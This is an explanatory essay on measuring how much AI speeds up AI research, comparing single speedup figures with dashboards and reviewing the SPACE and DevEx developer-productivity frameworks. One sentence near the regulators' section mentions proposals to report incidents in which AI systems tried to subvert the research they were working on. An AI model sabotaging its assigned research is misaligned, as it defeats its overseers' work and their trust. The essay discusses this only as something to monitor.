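# Developer productivity frameworks and single-number speedup figures for AI research

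## What does it mean to say that AI makes research twice as fast?

Productivity is output divided by input, such as tonnes of wheat per hectare. In software, the input is mostly programmers' time and the output is working software. Programmers and the people who build AI systems now hand much of their work to AI, so companies, outside evaluators and forecasters have begun to sum up AI's effect on AI research in a single figure. In November 2026, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The figure came from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit evaluator that had seen internal Anthropic data. Researchers who study software engineering distrust such figures. Their 2021 SPACE framework and 2023 DevEx framework both start from the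 view that no single metric captures a developer's productivity.

Research speedups are hard to measure partly because software has no natural unit. A ten-line fix for a fault that has been crashing a system all week can be more useful than a thousand lines that nobody uses. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), writing on METR's site, points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa still thinks the figure implies that researchers get more than twice as much done, but that inference assumes that the new code is as good as the old, line for line, and no wordier.

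Research output is even harder to count. A failed experiment may save a colleague a month of work, but nobody records that saving. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measures software progress as the reduction in computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If this year's methods reach last year's test score with half the computing power, that is a twofold gain. This is a good unit, but only for capabilities that tests can score.

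The measured speedup also depends on which input is counted. AI research takes researchers' time and enormous amounts of computing power, and AI assistants use computing power too. If a company triples its spending on computing, keeps its staff the same and doubles its output, output per researcher doubles but output per dollar of computing falls by a third.

### What AI research consists of

AI researchers come up with ideas, choose which to try, write and debug the code for an experiment, and gather the data it needs. They then run the experiment, often across many machines at once, and interpret the results, which give them new ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides the process along these lines. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on an expert workshop, adds communication and studying other people's work. It also notes that the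 labour at most leading companies falls roughly into scientists' tasks (hypotheses, experimental design, priorities) and engineers' tasks (code, monitoring, bugs, datasets). Ideas that work in experiments are used to train the next large model. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sketches a typical month in which one big training run uses most of the computing power and the research teams share the rest for small trial runs. The teams' share, called research compute, limits how many ideas they can test.

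AI helps more with some parts of the research loop than others. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to use judgement in choosing goals. An estimate of how much faster research has become therefore depends heavily on which part of the loop it covers.

### Four claims in one phrase

"Twice as fast" can refer to task speedup, which is the time a fixed task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Toner and colleagues quote an Anthropic account of security engineers who used to spend ten to fifteen minutes scanning code by hand to diagnose a problem and now finish three times as quickly. Their task speedup is three for that kind of problem.

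It can mean that a researcher gets twice as much useful work done in the same hours with AI as without it. This ratio is called researcher uplift, though Kwa calls it "serial researcher uplift" and others call it "serial labor acceleration". AI speeds up some of a researcher's tasks a great deal and others barely at all, so the uplift is normally smaller than the largest speedup on any single task.

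The claim can be about a whole field or company. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI progress is with AI assistance than it would be at the same moment without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland ask how many weeks of work without recent AI systems would equal one week with them. If the answer is five, the multiplier is five. Their version covers only improvements in software and holds the supply of computing power roughly fixed.

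The claim can also be about observed acceleration, which is the present rate of progress divided by an earlier rate, whatever caused the change. The AP sentence about Anthropic is an example, with "a year ago" as the point of comparison.

### One team in one month

A hypothetical team shows how much these can differ. Five researchers, each working 160 hours a month, are trying to make training a language model cheaper. One experiment takes eight hours of coding and eight hours of other work (choosing the idea, reading the results and discussing them). A year ago the team had no AI tools. It now has a coding assistant and twice as many machines.

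| | A year ago | This month, had there been no AI | This month, as it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of coding per experiment | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Hours of other work per experiment | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Experiments the team gets through | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Cut in the computing needed to reach a fixed test score | 2.6% | 4% | 5.2% |

Coding for one experiment takes two hours where it would have taken eight, so the task speedup on coding is 4.

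An experiment now takes a researcher ten hours instead of sixteen. The researcher can therefore run sixteen experiments in a 160-hour month instead of ten, so the researcher uplift is 1.6. The uplift could never exceed 2, however good the assistant became at coding. Each experiment would still require eight hours of other work, which limits the researcher to twenty experiments a month.

The team's progress rises by less than a factor of 1.6, though, because the assistant doesn't add any computing power. Eighty experiments have to share the computing that fifty would have had, so each one runs at a smaller scale and the team learns a bit less from it. The month's findings cut the cost of training by 5.2%, compared with the 4% the team would have managed unaided, so the progress multiplier is 1.3.

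A year ago the monthly cut was 2.6%, so the observed acceleration is 2.0, and it is accurate to say that the team is moving twice as fast as it was. AI accounts for a factor of 1.3 in that doubling, and the extra machines account for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

The team's numbers are made up, but forecasters expect the same kind of shrinkage at real companies. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI that speeds up coding about a hundredfold, and estimate that overall software progress would be about five times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments to finish and decide what to try next. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess that a fourfold speedup of labour at Anthropic would make AI progress only 1.75 times faster. Both figures are judgements more than measurements. Still, an engineer who says "four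 times" and a forecaster who says "less than two" may agree, since the engineer may be describing labour and the forecaster overall progress.

The researchers on the invented team do the same mixture of work as before, just more of it. Real people change the mixture when AI speeds up part of it, and then even the uplift question, "how much more does this person get done?", has more than one answer. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests, which are packaged changes to a program. A document takes an hour with or without AI. A pull request used to take five hours and now takes one. METR takes the value of the day's work to be the square root of documents times pull requests, so plenty of one is worth nothing without the other. The best plan, with or without AI, is to spend half the day on each. Before AI, that gave four documents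 and four-fifths of a pull request; now it gives four of each.

The engineer's speedup can be measured in three ways. Repeating the old day's output with the new tools would take 4.8 hours, so the speedup on the old tasks is a factor of 1.67. Producing the new day's output with the old tools would take 24 hours, so the speedup on the new tasks is a factor of 3. The value of the day's output has risen from about 1.8 to 4, a factor of 2.24. All three figures are correct, but the value figure matches researcher uplift as defined above, and under METR's simplifying assumptions it always lies between the other two. The figures differ most when people take on tasks that they would never have thought worth the time with the old tools. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks", and an engineer who does a lot of them will report a huge speedup on today's work, while the value of their output rises by a smaller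 factor.

### A comparison with a world nobody observes

The team can look up what it did a year ago and see what it did this month, but nobody can observe the middle column of its table, which is what the team would have done this month without the assistant. The progress multiplier has that figure as its denominator, so anyone who quotes a multiplier has had to estimate the figure from an experiment, a survey, or a model of how research works.

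The multiplier depends on how the imaginary world used for comparison is defined. Kokotajlo and Lifland remove only AI systems from after 2024, so the imaginary researchers keep their older tools. They also don't let either the real project or the imaginary one significantly expand its computing. Removing every AI tool back to the first code-completion programs would give a larger multiplier.

Observed acceleration avoids all this, since both rates are on record. But many things besides the tools change in a year. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures of AI capability that seemed to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new kind of model can speed up progress whether or not AI helped to invent it. The measures also leaned towards programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may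 not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

A speedup figure also depends on its starting point. METR's figure of about two for Anthropic compares the recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic's researchers were already using AI tools during that period, so the comparison leaves out whatever help the tools were giving then. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

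Observed acceleration can just as easily understate AI's effect. Suppose the invented team had run out of easy ideas and, without AI, would have achieved only a 2% cut this month. With the same multiplier of 1.3, it achieves 2.6%, the same as last year's pace. The observed acceleration is 1.0, and an outsider would conclude that the coding assistant had made no difference.

### One number or a dashboard

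A dashboard reports several measures side by side without combining them, which avoids the argument over which ratio to quote. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures for AI research, including how researchers spend their hours, how a company divides its computing power between activities, and how many defects turn up in AI-produced work. They think no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, but that different metrics can make up for one another's weaknesses. They would worry more if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while the defects in its work also increased than if only one of these happened.

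A composite index falls between the two approaches, combining several measures into one weighted score. It's easier to read than a dashboard, but it doesn't show how each measure changed, which is most of what makes a dashboard useful. If a team merges 60% more code while the share of its results that colleagues can reproduce falls by 20%, an index that weights the two equally goes up by 20%. It also goes up by 20% for a team that improves by 20% on both.

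Whether people prefer a single number or separate figures mostly depends on what they have to do with the answer. A multiplier of 1.3 is of little use to the manager of the hypothetical team. The separate figures are far more useful because they show that coding is no longer the main obstacle and that the team is now short of machines and time to think about results. A better coding assistant would therefore be a poor use of the budget.

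Forecasters, by contrast, need a number for the speedup because their models calculate with it. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that human researchers without AI help would probably need about four years to get from an AI that codes better than any person to one that does all of AI research better than any person. With a progress multiplier that rises from 5 to 25 along the way, their estimate falls to roughly 0.3 years. Small changes to the multiplier therefore move the forecast dates a lot. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model it replaced, in significant part because it assumes smaller speedups before that point.

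Regulators and the people who write companies' safety policies have reasons to want both a single speedup figure and several separate measures. A rule that triggers extra precautions at a certain pace needs a figure to compare with the trigger, and Anthropic's policy uses a doubling. People can still disagree over whether a company has reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A multiplier also doesn't show whether people still understand and check what AI systems do inside a laboratory, which a regulator may want to know. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments on several measures, including incidents in which AI systems tried to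 subvert the research they were working on.

More data alone may not settle the matter. Toner and colleagues found that experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so they can look at the same new evidence and keep their old views. That is some reason to publish the separate measures and let each reader combine them. But anyone who sets a threshold or makes a forecast still has to combine them, and the question is whether a single progress multiplier is a defensible way to do that or should be replaced by a set of separate measures.

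## What does the SPACE framework measure?

Software engineers were debating whether to measure productivity with one number or several well before AI could write much code. In 2021 Nicole Forsgren, then a vice-president at the code-hosting company GitHub, published *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* with Margaret-Anne Storey, Chandra Maddila, Thomas Zimmermann, Brian Houck and Jenna Butler. The article is for managers looking for "one metric that matters". It proposes five dimensions of productivity instead, whose initials spell SPACE. It draws on earlier research rather than a new experiment. Forsgren explained in InfoQ's *SPACE, a New Framework to Understand and Measure Developer Productivity* (2021) that it also draws on gaps the group had seen in how users and customers measured their own teams.

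### Five myths

Forsgren and colleagues begin with five beliefs that they think lead managers astray.

1. Productivity is all about activity. A rise in commits (saved changes to the code) can mean that a team has better tools, or that people are working evenings to make up for poor planning. The count looks the same either way.
2. Productivity is only about individual performance. Developers who guard their own output can slow everyone else down, because somebody has to review code and respond when a service fails at night.
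3. One metric can tell us everything. Managers would like a score that ranks teams across a company or a whole industry, but the meaning of any measure depends on the work a team does.
4. Productivity measures are useful only for managers. Managers have misused them, which makes developers wary, yet some developers track their own work and learn from it.
5. Productivity is only about engineering systems and tools. Mentoring, morale and shared knowledge matter too, and the usual measures mostly miss them.

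The warning about activity applies to Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code.

### The five dimensions

Satisfaction and well-being covers how fulfilled developers feel in their work, and how healthy and happy they are. Companies usually have to measure it by asking developers, for example, whether they would recommend their team to others, have the tools they need, or feel burned out. Forsgren and colleagues include this dimension partly because satisfaction and productivity are correlated, and they suggest that falling satisfaction could be an early warning of falling output.

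Performance is the outcome of a system or process. At its simplest, it means whether the code reliably did what it was supposed to do. Metrics include the absence of bugs, customer adoption and cost savings. These outcomes are hard to credit to one person because teams write most software and a good developer may have been assigned minor work.

Activity is the count of actions or outputs, such as design documents, commits, pull requests and code reviews. Engineering systems record most of these automatically as telemetry, so activity is the easiest dimension to measure. These records omit work such as talking a colleague out of a bad design. Forsgren and colleagues warn managers never to judge a person or a team on activity alone.

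Communication and collaboration covers how people and teams work together. This is hard to observe directly, so the suggested metrics are proxies: how easily people can find documentation or the right expert, how quickly finished work is merged into the shared code, how good the reviews are, and how long newcomers take to settle in.

Efficiency and flow is the ability to make progress with few interruptions or delays. For one developer, the measure could be hours of uninterrupted time or the answer to a survey question about staying focused. For a team, it could be the number of times work changes hands or how long work waits.

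The SPACE dimensions often conflict. A developer who blocks off every morning to concentrate gains flow, but colleagues wait until the afternoon for answers. A team that releases faster may ship more bugs.

Forsgren and colleagues also sort their example metrics into three levels: one person, a team or group, and a whole system, such as the pipeline that carries code from a developer's machine to customers. Activity might be measured by the number of commits for one person, by the number of "story points" finished (the team's own estimates of how big each job is) for a team, and by how often new versions go live for a system. Measures at different levels can move in opposite directions. For example, a developer can make more commits than ever in a month when the pipeline releases nothing. The paper's table of metrics also marks the ones that need extra caution, including lines of code, story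 points, staff retention and quality of meetings.

### Code review, measured five ways

Forsgren and colleagues use code review, in which another developer checks a change before it joins the shared code, to show that one everyday activity can be measured in every SPACE dimension.

For satisfaction, a company can ask developers how they feel about reviewing code. Some see it as a chance to teach and to shape the code, while others feel they do more than their share. For performance, the company can measure how fast reviews finish. That speed depends on the team as well as the person, because a developer might finish within an hour of the request while the team keeps every review open for 24 hours so that everyone can look. For activity, it can count completed reviews. For collaboration, someone can score the reviews for thoughtfulness.

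Efficiency and flow depends on timing. A review request in the middle of a hard problem breaks the reviewer's concentration, but a delayed review leaves the author stuck. Developers can review in batches, and the measure to watch is whether they do so often enough to avoid keeping others waiting.

A manager who sees only activity, such as forty reviews in a month, can't tell a generous mentor from someone who approves everything unread. Measuring only speed is no safer. Forsgren told InfoQ about a team that promised to handle every pull request within an hour. The requests interrupted people's coding, so they began to ignore them for a few hours at a time. Managers then turned on alerts for the whole team, and people grew tired of the alerts. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

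### Rules for choosing measures

Forsgren and colleagues advise teams to choose measures from at least three of the five dimensions rather than adopt every metric in the table. A team that already counts commits gains little by adding pull requests and hours of coding, since all three are activity metrics. It would learn more by measuring how satisfied developers are with their tools and how long pull requests take to merge.

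At least one measure should be perceptual, meaning it records what people report about their own work, usually in a survey. Telemetry can show that a developer had four free hours on Tuesday, but not that the developer spent them waiting for someone to explain the task.

Companies should also choose measures that are in tension, so that a manager who pushes too hard on one will see another get worse. They should choose only a few, because a long list of targets confuses people and lowers their motivation. Finally, they should report results anonymously and by group, so that a burnout survey doesn't become a record on individual employees.

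The paper's example of tension comes from the pandemic. When companies sent developers home in 2020, some measures of output rose, including commits and the speed of merging, but conversations with developers showed that some were struggling and close to burnout. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026), an account of how Microsoft measures its engineers, reports that pull requests per developer rose by more than 20% in the first two months of compulsory remote work, and that 78% of developers said they felt burned out. It doesn't give the burnout figure for the months before, so we can't tell how much the move home added. Still, with burnout that common, the 20% rise can't be read as simply good news.

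One part of Microsoft gave all its developers two unplanned days off. Pull requests fell on those days, but the teams made up the loss within 14 days, and the relief from burnout lasted 14 weeks. A manager who counted only that week's pull requests would have concluded that the days off had failed.

### A team that adopts coding agents

Suppose an eight-person team that runs a payments service starts using coding agents, AI systems that can write and test a whole change with little supervision. The team picks one measure for each dimension and compares the month before it started using them with a month half a year later.

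| Dimension | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and well-being | Developers content with how much reviewing they do | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Performance | Merged changes that caused a fault for customers | 5% | 10% |
| Activity | Pull requests merged in the month | 120 | 210 |
| Communication and collaboration | Authors' rating of the reviews they receive, out of 5 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
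| Efficiency and flow | Hours a finished change waits for review | 5 | 14 |

A director who sees only the activity row will conclude that output has risen by 75% and that eight people now do the work of fourteen. Cancelling two planned hires would look sensible.

The other rows suggest that the agents are producing changes faster than eight people can check them. Finished work waits nearly three times as long for review, and the reviews are worse. Faults have risen from 6 a month to 21. If each takes two working days to repair, repairs have gone from 12 to 42 of the team's 160 working days a month. The team was short of reviewers, and the director cut the supply by cancelling the hires.

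The agents have still helped. The team merged 114 fault-free changes before the agents and 189 after, a rise of 66%. Someone who saw only the satisfaction row might have removed the agents, which would also have been a mistake.

### What the paper leaves open

Whether this team has become more productive overall depends on how much a month of tired reviewers matters against 75 extra fault-free changes, and Forsgren and colleagues give no weights for comparing them. It also depends on which rate the index uses. The share of changes that caused a fault doubled from 5% to 10%, while the share that caused none fell only from 95% to 90%, so the team would score much worse on an index built on the failure rate than on one built on the success rate.

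The SPACE paper gives no cut-off values for how long a change may wait, or how low satisfaction can fall, before a manager should step in. This is partly deliberate, since the paper offers its activity metrics as templates for each organisation to adapt. A payments team and a games studio, for example, should probably tolerate different fault rates.

A more basic gap is that the paper doesn't test whether these five are the right dimensions. One such test would ask thousands of developers dozens of questions, check whether the answers fall into five clusters, and then check whether the clusters predict important outcomes outside the survey, such as who resigns or which products succeed. Without that, the boundaries are a matter of judgement, and they are inconsistent. The table lists story points "shipped" under performance and story points "completed" under activity. Release frequency is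 an example of flow in the text but is listed under activity in the table. Merge time is under collaboration in the table, but Forsgren gave InfoQ pull request turnaround time as an example of activity.

Houck conceded part of this in an interview with DX, a company that sells surveys of developers, saying that nearly any situation fits under SPACE and that some of its dimensions may be "a bit too much of a catch-all bucket". This breadth makes the framework easy to apply, but it also makes it hard for any finding to count against the framework.

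### Using SPACE to study AI tools

Researchers who study AI coding tools have mostly used SPACE as a checklist. The fullest survey, *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), sorts 39 studies of assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot by the dimensions they cover. Most cover more than one, but only 17 reach three, the minimum that Forsgren and colleagues recommend, and only 6 reach four. Of the 39 studies, 77% cover satisfaction and 26% cover communication. None examines well-being, which SPACE groups with satisfaction and which would have shown the burnout of 2020.

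The meaning of "communication and collaboration" has also shifted. In 2021 it meant how people work with one another, but of the ten AI studies in that category, seven examine how developers work with the assistant and three examine how they work with colleagues. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), which covered scientists who program, shows the same shift. Its questionnaire includes the statement "I learn from the responses this tool gives me" under this dimension, and a researcher who had stopped talking to colleagues could agree with it.

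In *The Fast and Spurious*, Afroz, Feng and colleagues (2025) found no validated SPACE survey, so they adapted questions from earlier research. They asked 415 software practitioners about 20 aspects of their work and compared frequent users of AI with everyone else. Among frequent users, 48% reported making more commits, against 8% of the others, and 56% reported closing more work items, against 9%. But the median score on every dimension fell in the range that meant "no change". About 65% of frequent users and 63% of the others said they felt exhausted.

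They conclude that AI moves effort from writing code to checking it and leaves the total roughly constant. The survey provides better evidence for the shift than for the constant total. About 84% of frequent users said AI had not cut the time they spend on reviews, but that includes everyone whose reviewing time stayed the same, and no question measured total effort. The survey also compares people who chose to use AI a lot with people who didn't, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

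Afroz and colleagues count lines of code changed per day as performance, but the SPACE paper lists lines of code under activity and advises caution in using it. Nearly three quarters of frequent users reported an increase in lines changed per day. Two thirds reported no change or a decline in the share of their tests that pass, which is much closer to an outcome. If lines of code are counted as activity instead, little of the performance gain remains.

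The choice of questions can change what a survey finds. *The SPACE of AI* (Houck, Lowdermilk and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 500 developers. Among regular users of AI, 88% said that it increased the number of tasks they completed, 62% that it increased their job satisfaction and 49% that it helped them collaborate effectively. In the survey by Afroz and colleagues, more than nine in ten frequent users reported no change in how many meetings they attended. The last two results both belong under "communication and collaboration", but one question was about effective teamwork and the other about the number of meetings, so a developer could truthfully give both answers.

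Some researchers have combined the dimensions into one score, which SPACE warns against. The survey of scientists averages its ratings across the questions, and Kaul (2025), in *SPACEX*, a project at the University of California, Davis, set out to build a single "holistic" metric from code repository records. A plain average across questions weights each dimension by how many questions it happens to have, so a dimension with seven questions counts seven times as much as a dimension with one.

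### Do the dimensions move separately, and are there enough of them?

Satisfaction and time saved are worth measuring separately because they don't always rise and fall together. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,989 developers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot. About 86% were satisfied with it, yet around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between the two answers was 0.34, so differences in time saved account for about 12% of the variation in satisfaction. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied even though Copilot saved them at most half an hour a week, while more than 100 saved over two hours a week and were neutral or dissatisfied.

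The result fits SPACE, but both answers are self-reports on coarse scales, which tends to weaken a correlation. It also covers only two questions, so it doesn't support SPACE's choice of five dimensions.

Chen and colleagues then interviewed 11 developers and identified six factors that mattered to them. Three have counterparts in SPACE or in the DORA metrics, an older set of four measures of how fast and how reliably a team delivers software. Neither covers the other three, which are whether developers can get by without asking others for help, whether their expertise is growing, and whether they feel ownership of the code. One interviewee said ownership is useful in practice because people who wrote most of a program know where to look when it breaks.

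Eleven interviews at one bank can't establish a new list of dimensions, and the developers were using Copilot, not the more independent agents that came later. Still, expertise is an important omission from SPACE. Every example metric in the SPACE paper describes how work is going now, but skill grows or declines over years. A team could score well on all five dimensions while its junior members learn nothing, and the people who could have repaired the system might have left by the time performance figures fell.

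The framework also has no obvious place for work that developers couldn't do before. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) draws on a survey of 331 Microsoft developers about what AI lets them do that they previously couldn't. In 45% of cases, developers described doing familiar work faster. In 37%, they described work that had been beyond their reach, and in 12%, new kinds of work, mostly building and directing AI agents. A developer's first working program in an unfamiliar language would add just one pull request to an activity count. Its time savings can't be measured either, because the developer wouldn't have attempted it without AI.

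### Microsoft's revision

The most thorough reworking of SPACE comes from Houck's employer. Houck and colleagues keep the 2021 rules about covering three dimensions, including perceptual measures and choosing metrics in tension, but they regroup the measures as speed, ease and quality. They add a fourth heading, thriving, as a check on the other three. If those improve while developers' well-being declines, managers treat the change as faulty. The main measure of speed is the time from the first plan for a feature to the day customers have it, and pull request counts remain mostly as supporting detail. Collaboration is no longer a dimension, and meetings appear chiefly as one of the things that take up developers' time.

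Microsoft's version fills two of the gaps in the original. It sets targets, such as a first pull request from every new engineer within seven days. Instead of weighting the measures, it counts a gain in speed, ease or quality only if the other two hold steady or improve. One of its main quality measures is the number of pull requests completed per incident, which has fallen from 20 to 10 for the imaginary payments team. The team's extra output therefore wouldn't count until its faults came down.

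For thriving, though, Houck and colleagues use a composite index. They label a developer's day "bad" if it contains enough friction from causes such as failed builds, constant switching between tasks and too little time to concentrate. By this measure, 52% of developer-days at Microsoft were bad. They limit the index to about six components, because longer lists confused people, and require each to be measurable daily. Combining several kinds of friction is easier to defend than combining friction with code quality, because all the components describe the same thing, obstacles to a developer's work.

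Houck and colleagues draw their evidence from internal data and describe their methods only briefly. In one example, a group of about 4,000 developers gave new hires a trivial first task to improve the "time to first pull request" figure. Those hires produced 23% more pull requests over the following year than a comparison group. Houck and colleagues present this as proof that a well-chosen metric does good even when people game it, but they measure the benefit in pull requests, the kind of activity count they distrust.

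Coding agents cause a similar problem for the quality measure, pull requests per incident. If an agent splits each change into five small pull requests and the number of incidents stays the same, the team scores five times better, though its software is no more reliable. Houck and colleagues expect AI to change what a pull request means, yet they count this ratio among the outcome measures that AI should leave stable.

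## What does the DevEx framework add, and what evidence supports it?

SPACE gives managers several kinds of measure but doesn't identify what is getting in developers' way. *DevEx* (Noda, Storey and colleagues, 2023) aims to do that. Nicole Forsgren and Margaret-Anne Storey worked on both frameworks. Storey told Gergely Orosz, of the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, that companies had found SPACE too broad to apply easily, and that many still fell back on counting pull requests, which SPACE's designers don't recommend.

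DevEx is short for "developer experience", meaning how developers feel about, think about and value their work. Noda and colleagues argue that a company gets more done by removing the obstacles its developers meet every day than by tracking how much they produce.

### Three sources of friction

Feedback loops are the responses developers get to what they do, such as whether code compiles, tests pass or a colleague approves a change. A slow response delays developers and also interrupts them, because they start something else while they wait and then have to drop it when the response arrives.

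Cognitive load is the mental processing that a task requires. Some of it comes from the problem itself, since a payments system has to handle refunds and foreign currencies whoever writes it. Badly organised code, missing documentation and awkward tools add more, and a company can reduce that part.

Flow state is complete absorption in a task, with energy and enjoyment. Meetings, interruptions and unplanned work disrupt it. Dull tasks and unclear goals do too, so a developer with an empty calendar may still never reach it.

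The three dimensions condense a list of 25 factors from an earlier interview study. Greiler, Storey and Noda (2022), in *An Actionable Framework for Understanding and Improving Developer Experience*, interviewed 21 developers for 45 to 90 minutes each. They asked what affected the developers' experience, then showed them a list of factors from previous research to prompt further answers. They stopped recruiting once three interviews in a row produced nothing new. They found the developers through their own contacts, and only one was a woman. Interviews like these are a good way to discover what bothers developers, but 21 of them can't show how common each problem is or how large its effect is.

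How the 25 factors became three dimensions is less clear. Noda and colleagues write that the dimensions "emerged from real-world application" of the interview research, and they describe no statistical test of the grouping. They still claim that the three dimensions cover the full range of friction. That is hard to accept, because their paper also stresses how much developers benefit from feeling psychologically safe on a team, and a developer who is afraid to admit a mistake doesn't obviously have a problem with feedback, cognitive load or flow.

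### Opinions and timings

Noda and colleagues use two kinds of evidence for each of the three dimensions. Perceptions are what developers think of their work, and workflow measures are timings and counts of what systems and processes do. Some of their examples follow.

| | Feedback loops | Cognitive load | Flow state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptions | Satisfaction with the time it takes to check or release a change | How complex the code seems; how easy the documentation is to understand | Felt ability to focus; clarity of goals |
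| Workflows | Time to get a code review, a test result or an answer to a technical question | Manual steps needed to release a change | Blocks of time without meetings; number of unplanned requests |

The table needs both rows because developers' opinions can differ from measured times. In the paper's example of code review, a company's records may show that reviewers respond quickly, while developers find reviews disruptive because the requests keep interrupting their own work. Developers can also be content with a build process that timings show to be slow, because they have become used to waiting.

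Having both rows also helps to choose a remedy. In the imaginary payments team, finished changes were waiting 14 hours for review after the team started using coding agents. Suppose the developers say they don't mind the wait, because they start another agent in the meantime, but that they no longer understand the code they are approving. Cognitive load is then the worse problem, and smaller, better explained changes would help more than faster reviews.

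Above the detailed measures, Noda and colleagues place a few overall "North Star" measures: how easy developers find it to deliver software, how engaged or satisfied they are, and how productive they feel. These are meant to show when an improvement in one area causes harm in another. For example, cutting meetings gives developers more time to concentrate but can make it harder to work together, and overall satisfaction would fall if the second effect were larger.

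All three North Star metrics are survey answers, and none of them covers whether the software works or whether anyone wants it. DevEx is therefore better at explaining why a team is slow than at measuring what it achieves, so a company that adopts it also needs a measure of results.

The paper supports its approach with two company stories, of which eBay's is the stronger. eBay surveys its developers every quarter and used the results to fix tools, fill gaps in documentation and remove manual steps. Within a year, its developers were releasing twice as often, and changes reached customers in about a sixth of the time. That is a large improvement, but there is no comparison group, and eBay was in the middle of a multiyear programme to speed up software delivery.

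### What 219 developers reported

A follow-up, *DevEx in Action* (2023), tested the three dimensions statistically. Forsgren, Kalliamvakou and colleagues invited 2,213 developers at companies that were customers of the developer-survey firm DX, and 219 (9.9%) completed the questionnaire within five weeks. A post on Microsoft's Azure site by one of the study's authors gives the sample as "more than 2000 developers", which appears to be the number invited.

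The questionnaire had nine questions about developer experience and nine about outcomes for the developer, the team and the organisation. The statistical model estimated how strongly each dimension is associated with each outcome, holding the other two dimensions constant. A coefficient of 0.31 means that developers who score one standard deviation higher on flow tend to score 0.31 standard deviations higher on the outcome.

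| Outcome | Flow state | Fast feedback | Low cognitive load | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (learning, feeling productive, creativity) | 0.31 | Not significant | 0.25 | 23% |
| Team (code quality, technical debt) | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 32% |
| Organisation (retention, innovation, meeting goals, profit) | 0.17 | Not significant | 0.33 | 20% |

Flow and low cognitive load were associated with better answers on every outcome. The results for feedback loops were much weaker. Forsgren and colleagues suggest this is because they measured feedback with only two questions, one about getting answers to technical questions and one about code reviews. The survey left out builds and automated tests, which take up a good part of the feedback column in the 2023 paper, so the weaker results may reflect the questionnaire more than feedback itself.

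The largest coefficient, 0.42, is less impressive given the questions it is based on. One of the cognitive load questions asks how often developers can easily understand the code they work with, and one of the team outcomes is how they rate the quality of that code. People who work on messy code will give unfavorable answers to both. It is at least as plausible that poor code caused the cognitive load as that the load caused the poor code.

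The study's outcomes are also self-reported. It measures "profit" by whether employees agree that their organisation is profitable, and "retention" by how often they look for jobs elsewhere. Each respondent answered the questions on both the dimensions and the outcomes, so someone in a good mood, or fond of their employer, would rate both higher.

The figures people quote from the study come from simpler comparisons. Developers with a lot of time for deep work "feel 50 percent more productive" than those without it, and those who understand their code well feel 42% more productive than those who don't. Developers rated how strongly they agreed, on a five-point scale, that they had felt very productive over the past month. A rise from 2.6 to 3.9 on that scale would be 50%, and so would a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of people who agree. Neither would show that developers got 50% more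 work done.

Developers who get fast code reviews feel 20% more innovative than those who wait, but in the model, feedback had no significant effect on the developer or organisation outcomes, which include creativity and innovation. Companies with fast reviews probably also have better tools and fewer interruptions, and the simple comparison doesn't separate the effects of these from the effect of the reviews.

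Forsgren and colleagues acknowledge that their sample comes from companies already paying to improve developer experience, and that a survey taken at one moment can't follow changes over time. Three of them also have ties to DX, which administered the survey and sells similar ones. Noda runs the company, Greiler was its head of research, and Storey is its chief scientist. The paper discloses these roles, and its unfavorable result on feedback loops is some sign that the researchers reported what they found. Still, the finding that developer experience matters favors DX's business. Later accounts have overstated the evidence. Houck, who also worked on the study, and colleagues write in their description of Microsoft's system that the study "proved" that improving developer experience led to gains, including profitability.

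Microsoft has better evidence on flow from an intervention of its own. In late 2025, the leaders of its CoreAI group, which has thousands of developers, set a goal of at least 25 hours of uninterrupted time a week for the 20% of developers who had the least. Teams moved meetings into fixed windows and told people that they could decline them. Houck and colleagues report that within eight weeks, uninterrupted time had risen by 2.1 hours per developer per week, twice the rise in a control group. Pull requests rose by 13%, about four times the control group's rise.

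Here the change came before the result, which a single survey cannot show. But the teams gained only about an hour more focus time a week than the control group (2.5% of a 40-hour week), while their pull requests rose by about ten percentage points more. Better concentration alone is unlikely to explain that difference. Executives were also reviewing the teams' progress every two weeks, which may have encouraged people to finish more pull requests regardless of how many meetings they attended.

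### Do developers' reports match the logs?

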